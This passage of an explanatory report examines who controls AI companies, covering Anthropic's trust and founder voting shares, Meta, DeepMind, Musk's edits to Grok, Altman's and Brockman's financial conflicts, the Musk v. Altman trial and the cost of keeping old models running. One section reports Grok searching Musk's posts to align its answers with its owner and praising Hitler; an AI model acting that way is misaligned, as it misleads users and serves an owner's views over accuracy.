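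The founders needed a special share because their own holdings are small. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Each founder also holds about 240 million Class A shares. On the same rough count, these add about seven percentage points, so the founders cast about 57% of the general vote when they all agree. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei can also vote shares belonging to two charities.

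The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other six. If no majority forms, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which would leave the decision to ordinary shareholders. The founders can also sell or give away nearly all their stock without losing their say, which is unusual even among technology companies. They could then keep their power with little money at stake.

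The trust's share has no expiry date, but the Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote. They could not replace the board quickly because, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would move to staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year.

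### How the trust works

Anthropic created the trust because it thought the PBC form was not enough to make directors accountable to the public. The trustees can dismiss directors and do not profit from the company's growth. The trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026, so outsiders have had little chance to see how it would use a board majority.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and Dario's sister. An ordinary listed company would need independent directors on that committee. She can serve because the trust, which is meant to check the founders, controls the board, and Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the rule as a "controlled company".

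Four of the five trustee positions were filled when Anthropic listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees hold no equity, and Anthropic describes them as independent of its management and investors. The Information reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings.

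Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, when Dario and Daniela Amodei were both on its board. Critics see this as a weakness because people the founders found congenial then chose the next trustees. The effect may fade with time, since Shah is the only one of the original five still serving. Another, Paul Christiano, now helps to oversee OpenAI. But a group that picks its own members can keep its outlook long after the first ones leave, and no outside group votes on who joins.

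A second criticism is that the trustees do not set strategy, so they cannot order Anthropic to spend more on safety research or to keep a particular model available. The reply is that a body that set strategy would be judging its own decisions, as most directors of the OpenAI Foundation would have to. This is a good reason not to make the trustees managers, but it doesn't show that choosing directors gives them enough influence over urgent decisions.

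Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees have run large institutions and advised governments, but none made a career in AI safety research. They may be good at recognising when managers are being evasive but less able to judge technical evidence about a model. OpenAI's safety committee, which includes Kolter and Christiano, has more technical expertise.

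### How the founders could change the trust

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not give a percentage. Anthropic said it included this override because the trust was an experiment and might need correction. After reading the October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. The employees would presumably vote through the Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

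How much support the founders need from other voters depends on the size of the required majority. To take two hypothetical thresholds, founders with 57% of the general vote would need less than a quarter of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, but about two-thirds of them to reach 85%. A separate employee vote would let staff block a change that both the founders and the outside shareholders wanted.

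Before the listing, the company charter alone did not allow shareholders to abolish the trust's powers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. The post inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement. By early October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust could appoint. Nobody can properly assess the trust's independence without knowing the terms of both.

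Giving employees a part in the override could either protect the trust or weaken it. OpenAI's staff backed Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's staff might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety, since many early recruits were worried about AI's dangers. But the staff has grown, and most employees now own stock that they can sell on an exchange, so a vote on whether to weaken the trust would also affect their own wealth.

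### If the trust wants a model withheld

If the trustees believed a new model was too dangerous to release and all seven founders wanted to release it, management would decide first, and most releases need not reach the board. The exception is when the case for release relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models. The trustees could then stop the process by refusing to approve the risk report. But management writes that report, so it has some influence over whether the exception applies.

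In other cases, the trustees have to work through the directors. A board can overrule its chief executive on any business decision, so if all four directors elected by the trust oppose the release, they can outvote the other three. But those directors do not have to follow the trustees' wishes, because they owe the company their own judgment. Under the balancing duty, they could reasonably conclude that the model's benefits justify the risk.

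One vacant board seat can let Anthropic's management win a vote that the trust's directors would otherwise have won. In early October 2026, the board had only three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The trust had the right to elect a majority, but its fourth director had resigned in May and it had not replaced him, so it had lacked a majority for about five months. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and one director elected by investors. If the board had split three against three, the charter then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest.

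The trust can replace the directors it elected if they favour the release. But Zinner reports that one of the four appointments needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven seats. Replacing directors also takes time, and management could release the model in the meantime. A new majority could still withdraw the model from the app and the API, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but it could not undo harm already done.

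The founders can't use their 50.1% to dismiss the trust's directors, because the general vote doesn't cover those seats. They can only seek employees' support for changing the trust, or threaten to leave. On paper, the trust wins if its four seats are full, its directors agree with it and the staff don't help the founders override it. Its position is much stronger when it has months to act than when management plans to release a model the following week.

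### If shareholders want an old model retired

Suppose an old Claude model loses $2 billion a year, and pension funds that own much of the Class A stock want Anthropic to retire it. The board prefers to keep the model because some users depend on it. The funds could propose a shareholder resolution, but the founders alone could defeat it, even if every other shareholder supported it.

The funds would do better if the founders were too divided to form a majority. The Class F votes would then follow the public's, so a resolution with 70% support among the public's Class A shares could pass easily. But Delaware law gives the management of the business to the directors, and a shareholder resolution about a single product is normally only advice. To force the company to act, the funds would have to replace the board. The general vote fills only three seats, and the founders control that vote as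 long as they stay united. A lawsuit over the balancing duty would probably fail too, because keeping a model for users who rely on it is close to the kind of choice the PBC form exists to protect.

The board therefore prevails in every formal dispute, but investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' pay. Suppliers also have some influence through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such a target would not always favour retiring a model, since even an unprofitable one may bring in revenue. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

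The founders say they want this insulation to protect costly decisions. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, which Vonk summarises, they commit to keeping Claude free of advertising and reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. Outside shareholders cannot make the founders honour or abandon either promise, and they cannot make the board keep an old model that management has decided to retire. In a dispute about an ordinary product, the structure mainly protects the judgment of current management.

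### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind, a London research company, sought an outside check after selling itself to Google in 2014. Google had accepted conditions that included an ethics board and a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had spent years after the sale negotiating for more autonomy. Its leaders had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI.

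Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in April 2021. A board mostly of senior Google executives, rather than an independent body, would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind said its partnership with Google had been extremely successful and had made its scientific breakthroughs possible. That defence has some force, because DeepMind lost hundreds of millions of pounds in 2019 and depended on Google for money and computing power.

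Anthropic's founders could put a trust into the company's charter while they still controlled the company, but DeepMind's founders had to ask an owner who had little reason to agree. Alphabet's executives and directors can now overrule Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can choose those directors if they vote together. None of them has a legal duty to put DeepMind's original aims ahead of Alphabet's shareholders.

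The ban on military use shows how weak such a condition can become. In 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its ties with military organisations and create a new governance body. Their concerns included Google's work for the Israeli government, which Google said was not directed at highly sensitive or military work involving weapons or intelligence. The employees could only petition Google's management, and no trustee or foundation could order an inquiry or replace directors who ignored them.

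### Meta under Zuckerberg's votes

Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta, and he holds a majority of the votes, so he can re-elect or replace every director each year. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported a shareholder proposal to appoint an independent chair, according to an analysis by the shareholder group Open MIC. The proposal failed because Zuckerberg voted against it.

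Shareholders have still influenced Zuckerberg through the market. By October 2022, Meta's shares had lost well over half their value that year. That month, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Meta to cut its staff costs by at least a fifth and to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the "metaverse", Zuckerberg's project for virtual worlds. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would cut 11,000 jobs, about 13% of its staff. But the division responsible for the metaverse lost more money in 2023 than in 2022. Investors seem to have influenced his spending elsewhere, but he kept the project he cared about most.

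Meta has one independent body with binding powers, the Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust. The board decides whether particular posts on Facebook and Instagram should stay up, but it can only advise on broader policies and doesn't govern AI models. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty, but it had no power to reverse them.

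Meta's policy on publishing model weights also depends largely on Zuckerberg. In July 2024 he published an essay that called open-source AI the path forward. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the risks of superintelligence. Chief executives can reasonably change their minds about a technology, and the later position may have been safer. But if either choice had served Zuckerberg at the public's expense, other shareholders could not have voted to overturn it.

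### xAI and the changes to Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to a PBC that carries a stated duty to the public. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed the company had given up that status by May 2024. It had done so within months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission.

Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's other directors can advise him, refuse to approve a decision or resign, but he has the votes to replace most of the board. He would lose that power only if he sold or gave away much of his voting stock.

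The clearest allegation that Musk's preferences changed an AI product concerns Grok's political answers. In June 2025 he publicly rejected an answer about political violence in the United States, saying that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that he was working on it. The following month, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (New York Times, 2025) reported that by the next day Grok was naming low fertility rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

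The newspaper tested whether the change went beyond one answer. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Reporters put 41 political questions to versions of Grok with different instructions from that period. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The results support the claim that xAI changed Grok's politics by editing its instructions, but they also show that xAI did not fully control the outcome.

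Users also noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a question about Israel and the Palestinians. He found no instruction telling the model to consult Musk and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none of its own and looked for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

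xAI's explanation is plausible for the searches, but it does not account for the answer that Musk had promised to fix. His own defence was that the earlier answers were wrong and repeated the media's bias. A chief executive may correct a product that he thinks is inaccurate, and people at other AI companies also decide how their models should discuss politics. Nor do the edits show that Musk made money from them. If they served him personally, the benefit was influence over what Grok told its users.

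Public pressure did restrain xAI to some extent. After Grok praised Hitler in posts on 8 July 2025, the company apologised and removed an instruction encouraging "politically incorrect" claims. It blamed a change to the software around Grok, which it said had made the model echo extremist posts by users. Users and the press can therefore force a correction when a failure is conspicuous and embarrassing. They are much less likely to notice a small edit that moves thousands of answers slightly towards the founder's opinions, and xAI had no independent body whose job was to look for one.

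## What founders stand to gain

Musk's edits to Grok may have brought him influence, but most allegations of personal gain at AI companies concern money. The earlier example of a founder who owned half of a hardware supplier is one case of a general rule.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction a of the AI company and a fraction b of a supplier. A contract between the two companies raises the supplier's market value by V, and the AI company pays x more than a fair price. Taxes aside, the founder gains bV − ax. If the founder owns no shares in the AI company, a is zero and overpaying costs the founder nothing. A fairly priced contract, where x is zero, can also enrich the founder without hurting anyone, because investors may value a supplier more highly once it has a famous customer.

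### Altman's investments outside OpenAI

OpenAI paid Altman $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. He holds no direct equity in the company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator he used to run. He told Vanity Fair that this interest was tiny and that he regretted not taking shares. Dina quotes him as calling the lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing".

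Altman has no shares in OpenAI, so a higher valuation adds little to his wealth. Some people take his lack of shares as a sign that he isn't working for money, but it also means he would lose almost nothing if OpenAI overpaid a company he owned. Most chief executives of listed companies own shares in them and would bear part of that loss.

His fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion, comes from investments in hundreds of other companies. He has pledged some of his start-up shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan, which he uses to invest further. A higher valuation for one of those start-ups could therefore let him borrow more without selling anything.

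In May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives their values at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences. These figures do not measure how much of the value came from the companies' business with OpenAI. Stripe has many other large customers, so a contract with OpenAI probably matters much less to its value than to Helion's.

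### Helion

Helion has no revenue and is trying to build the world's first commercial fusion power plant. Altman put $375 million into it in 2021 and owns roughly a third. He chaired its board until March 2026, GeekWire reports, while spending what he called "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power.

Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement that gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal had involved, Altman said it covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. The recusal he described did not cover the earlier stage, when he proposed the partnership and recommended it to the people who would decide.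 Alphabet's review committee has a stricter rule, which keeps a member with a stake out of both the discussion and the vote. Neither Altman's reported testimony nor Helion's public statement names the people who approved the agreement.

According to Business Today, Altman later made a much larger proposal, that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion as part of a funding round expected to reach $1 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. At the proposed price, Helion would have been worth about $35 billion, over six times as much as before, and the paper value of Altman's stake would have risen from about $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some avoided an internal channel about the proposal because they feared that their messages might become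 evidence in court.

OpenAI declined to invest, so its controls, or at least its staff's scepticism, stopped a deal that could have made its chief executive billions of dollars richer on paper. The proposal is still the strongest public evidence for the personal-gain claim, because it was Altman's idea and he stood to receive a very large benefit that OpenAI's shareholders would not have shared. He may also have believed that the deal was good for OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. He had, after all, put $375 million of his own money into Helion before ChatGPT existed.

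OpenAI instead got the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. During the talks, Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that OpenAI would be guaranteed 12.5% of Helion's output. If both figures are right, Helion would have to reach about 400 gigawatts by then, roughly a third of the United States' generating capacity today. OpenAI may lose little if Helion fails, since Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought power from Helion.

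The agreement is already useful to Helion, which has cited it in talks with investors. In April 2026 Helion was reportedly seeking $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, which would make Altman's stake worth around $4.5 billion. Not all of the increase in the stake's value would be due to OpenAI, but the agreement could have added a great deal to Altman's wealth even if its terms were fair to OpenAI.

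Altman also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI's conflict rules may not cover such a request, because OpenAI would not be a party to the deal. SoftBank could have had good reasons of its own to invest in fusion, but it also had a reason to please OpenAI's chief executive.

In the summer of 2025, Altman suggested that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had invested. People close to OpenAI said in April that talks about a deal were no longer active. In January 2026, OpenAI backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped start. He sits on Merge's board but holds no equity in the company, so a higher valuation would not directly enrich him.

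### Reddit and Cerebras

Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million on the day it listed in 2024. That May, Reddit agreed to let OpenAI use its content, in a deal that GeekWire values at $200 million. Altman took part in the negotiations. He testified that the deal emerged from mediation after a threat to sue, and that OpenAI's directors wanted him there because he knew the background best. He described the arrangement as a "standard corporate recusal", in which other people were in the room with him and the board was to approve any final terms.

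Altman helped to negotiate the deal, so he did not recuse himself in the usual sense. Board approval can still protect a company if the directors know about the conflict and check the price. OpenAI's directors almost certainly knew about this conflict, because Reddit's public filings disclosed Altman's stake. The press had reported that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for similar access. OpenAI's $200 million would be a comparable price if it covered a little over three years, but reports of the testimony do not give the length of the deal. A 10% rise in Reddit's share price would have added about $60 million to the value of Altman's stake. He had sold the stake by the end of 2025.

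Cerebras, an AI chip maker, has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, worth 50 times as much as the Reddit deal. Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If the contract had doubled Cerebras's value, he would have gained less than a thousandth of his estimated fortune. The deal may still have been bad for OpenAI, but Altman is unlikely to have wanted it for the money his stake would earn.

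### The congressional and state inquiries

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May about whether insiders were using nonprofits' capital to inflate the value of other companies they owned. Its letter cites the reported Helion proposal, as well as reporting that some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

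OpenAI's new board later set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but never published its rules. The House committee asked OpenAI to provide those rules, all related records since 2015 and a briefing from one of its legal officers by 22 May. It did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that it had.

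Republican attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to examine Altman's conduct. Reuters names ten, including the six that The Decoder counted. The attorneys general argued that index funds would automatically buy OpenAI's shares after a listing, so state pension funds and small investors would lose money if self-dealing hurt the company.

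OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Helion's spokesperson said that Altman had stepped out of a potential deal between the companies. These statements address who made the final decision, but they don't explain why Altman could propose the $500 million investment or how OpenAI judged the price of the deals it signed.

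The SEC declined to comment on the request, and neither it nor the House committee is known to have published any findings. Chang (2026) notes in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* that OpenAI's confidential filing for a share sale in June gave the SEC a separate opportunity to examine these deals. When Altman postponed the listing, he also delayed the public prospectus in which investors could read about them.

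### Brockman's stake and his journal

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that he had invested none of his own money. His stake was about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. The same share would be worth more than $40 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November. Brockman therefore gains from almost any decision that makes OpenAI more valuable, including profitable decisions about its models.

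Brockman also has interests in suppliers. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he owns part of Helion, and that he held shares in Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy it. He also benefited from OpenAI's business with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Brockman said that he took part in discussions about both Cerebras and CoreWeave, and that he believed he had told Shivon Zilis, then an OpenAI director, about his stakes. His large holding in OpenAI gives him some reason to resist deals that are bad for the company. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier and the supplier's value rose by the same amount, he would gain overall only if he owned more than 3.5% of the supplier.

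In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office warned in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that. The arrangement weakens Altman's recusals, because when Altman steps out of a decision about one of his investments, Brockman, his closest colleague, may still have a financial interest in the outcome.

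Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal and read from it at the trial. In one entry he considered whether to accept Musk as OpenAI's leader or raise money without him, and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the entry to August 2018, but Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates it to 2017. 2017 fits better, because Brockman described a chance to "get out from Elon", and Musk left the board in February 2018.

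Molo asked Brockman why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman said he had asked Altman how to donate. He also admitted that he had never made a $100,000 donation he had promised in 2015, but testified that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports that he said he received his stake in 2018, when nothing suggested OpenAI would succeed financially.

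Brockman's journal, which he had to read out in court, is unusually direct evidence of motive because few executives write down what they hope to earn. It shows that he thought about becoming a billionaire while choosing OpenAI's future structure. But in the same entry he also asked whether Musk was the leader he would pick, so the journal doesn't prove that he would have chosen differently without the prospect of that wealth.

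### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of obtaining about $38 million from him by promising to build a nonprofit, then turning it into a commercial company that made insiders rich. Two claims against them reached trial in late April 2026. For breach of charitable trust, Musk alleged that they had misused assets given for a public purpose. For unjust enrichment, he alleged that they had obtained money wrongfully and should give it up. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

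Elon Musk asked the court to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from OpenAI's leadership, undo the company's commercial structure and return up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, although some reports put the sum at $150 billion. Musk renounced any personal share of the money, according to The Next Web. He still had a commercial interest in the case because his company, xAI, competes with OpenAI.

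Musk's side relied heavily on Brockman's journal entry of 6 November 2017. In it, Brockman wrote that the founders "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because this would be a lie if they converted it three months later. He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "morally bankrupt". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of the journal when she refused to end the case before trial. According to *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), she found that the notes could be read in several ways, one of which supported Musk's fraud claim.

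OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes longer extracts and gives a different explanation. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. They never accepted, because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then create a company without his approval. This explanation fits the sentence about a lie reasonably well, but it is harder to reconcile with another line in the same entry, which predicts that Musk will "correctly" say they weren't honest with him in the end.

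OpenAI's evidence concerned what Musk had wanted. Notes of a call in September 2017 show him discussing how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of company, with the nonprofit surviving "in some form". OpenAI says that he demanded majority ownership and full control, and that talks ended when the others refused. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports Altman's testimony that a commercial structure was the only way to raise enough money. If this account is right, Musk can hardly have objected to private profit itself in 2017. But his motives do not determine whether Altman and Brockman later broke a duty to the charity.

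Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no conclusive evidence. Former directors described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman said he believed he was trustworthy. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer, Molo, said the nonprofit had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. He also rejected the defence that the nonprofit held a valuable stake in OpenAI, comparing it to a robber's excuse that he had left most of the money in the bank.

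On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not decide whether his claims had merit. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim, so he needed a breach that he could not have acted on before August 2021. He argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating in 2017 and that it had created its commercial company in 2019. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

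Each side described the result in its own favour. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding was "a substantive one" and showed that Musk had saved up his claims to attack a competitor. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports Molo's point that the jury made no finding on the charitable trust. Molo is right about what the jury decided, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves. The testimony and documents are still available to anyone who wants to judge.

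Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's verdict, which would make an appeal difficult because the timing was a question of fact. OpenAI has since said that the court affirmed the verdict, probably referring to the trial judge's decision. No ruling from the Ninth Circuit has been reported.

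### Anthropic's co-founders

At the listing price of $83, each co-founder's roughly 240 million Anthropic shares were worth nearly $20 billion, and all seven co-founders' shares were worth about $139 billion together. Based on a rough count of 18 billion total shares, each co-founder owns about 1.3% of the company. Like Brockman, they gain from anything that raises their company's value. Unlike other shareholders, they also keep control of the general vote through the Class F share.

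In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all seven Anthropic co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, each would keep about $4 billion of a $20 billion holding. The pledge reduces how much of each extra dollar a founder can personally spend, but founders still have reason to want a higher share price. A founder who hopes to fund medical research or AI safety may want the money as much as one who hopes to spend it personally. Large donors also gain influence over the causes they support. The pledge is better evidence of how the founders intend to use their wealth than of how they run the company, and outsiders can verify it only as the donations are made.

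No Anthropic founder has faced an inquiry over a stake in a supplier like those into Altman's investments. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, but any profit on those contracts goes to Google's and Amazon's shareholders. The founders would have a conflict like Altman's only if they personally owned a significant part of a supplier. Family ties can also create conflicts. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025. Hiring a relative is not in itself evidence of favouritism, but it matters who set his pay and duties.

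### Musk's companies

Musk has often run the companies on both sides of a deal. In March 2025 xAI bought his social network, X, in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In January 2026 his car company, Tesla, agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, and the next month SpaceX bought xAI, reportedly at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the two acquisitions.

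When a founder owns shares in both companies in a deal, he gains from an overpayment if he owns a larger share of the company receiving it than of the company making it. If he owned 40% of both, an overpayment would leave his wealth unchanged, though it would move money between the other shareholders. Musk owned a much smaller share of Tesla than of xAI, so he would have benefited if Tesla had overpaid for its investment in xAI. Tesla said that it invested on the same market terms as others in the funding round. That is a reasonable defence if those investors negotiated independently, because they had no reason to overpay for Musk's benefit.

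OpenAI makes a similar accusation about Musk's time on its own board. It says that in early 2017 he asked the nonprofit to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and that several researchers spent significant time on it. One of them, Andrej Karpathy, then joined Tesla. If the account is accurate, a charity's staff did work that benefited a company in which one of the charity's directors owned a large stake. OpenAI published the accusation while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. Judging the arrangement fairly would require knowing whether Tesla paid for the help or OpenAI got something useful in return.

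### How product decisions affect each founder

| Person | Supplier contracts | Company valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Could gain, above all through Helion | Almost no gain |
| Brockman | Could gain through Helion, Cerebras and CoreWeave | Gains through about 3.5% of OpenAI |
| Each Anthropic co-founder | No significant supplier stake known | Gains through about 1.3% of Anthropic |
| Musk | Could gain from deals between his own companies | Gains through his SpaceX shares |

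Retiring a model affects a founder's wealth mainly through the company's valuation. If a company saves $10 million a year by retiring a model, and investors value each dollar of annual profit at $30, the company's value rises by $300 million. Brockman's share of such a gain at OpenAI would be about $10 million, or 0.035% of his $30 billion. An Anthropic co-founder would gain about $4 million from the same rise in Anthropic's value. Both founders seem very unlikely to retire a model for that money.

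The gains are much larger if the model loses $2 billion a year, as in the earlier Claude example. On the same assumptions, Brockman would gain about $2.1 billion and an Anthropic co-founder about $800 million. Those are serious incentives, but other shareholders would have them too, so they support the profit claim more than the personal-gain claim. Altman would gain almost nothing through OpenAI in either case. His stakes in suppliers also give him no obvious reason to prefer one model to another, since every model needs chips and electricity.

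## How companies decide which models to keep available

A company that keeps an old model available has to reserve hardware for it, even when nobody is using it. As users leave, each remaining user costs more to serve, and eventually the company would earn more by retiring the model. Companies also withdraw or withhold models because they judge them unsafe, because a government orders it, or because they want an advantage over rivals or a simpler range of products.

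### Why rarely used models cost more per user

Chatbots run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve a batch of requests from different users, so larger batches lower the cost of each request.

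Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one GPU holds the whole model and conversations are short:

GPU time per token = the larger of (time to read the weights ÷ requests in the batch) and (time to do the arithmetic for one token)

Erdil assumes that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, rents for $2 an hour. If it runs a model with 30 billion two-byte weights, reading the weights takes about 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.06 milliseconds. With 300 requests in the batch, the reading and the arithmetic take roughly the same time, and the hardware costs about 3 cents per million tokens. The cost rises to about $1 with ten requests and about $10 with one.

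All the requests in a batch must be for the same model, so a company can't fill the gaps in an old model's batches with requests for a newer one. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting waste at Alibaba, whose cloud service was handling requests for 779 models. The least popular 94.1% of them received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. On average, a request to one of these models occupied about 16 times as much hardware as a request to a popular one.

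Other burdens of keeping a model available barely depend on the number of users. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* mentions support, evaluation, safety monitoring and a more cluttered menu. Engineers also have to test new safeguards on the model and fix security flaws in the software that runs it, and the company can still be sued over the model's answers.

### Comparing the cost with the revenue at risk

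A rough estimate of whether retirement pays needs two formulas:

Yearly cost = (peak tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per machine) × yearly cost of a machine + fixed upkeep

Revenue at risk = users who would cancel × yearly price

The first formula uses peak demand because users expect an answer even at the busiest hour. In the example below, a machine has eight GPUs at $2 an hour each, or about $140,000 a year in total, and produces 10,000 tokens a second. Peak demand is two tokens a second per user, averaged over all users, and fixed upkeep is $5 million. The company keeps at least four machines running in case some fail. A fifth of the users would cancel a $20 monthly subscription if the model disappeared.

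| Users | Machines | Yearly cost | Cost per user | Revenue at risk |
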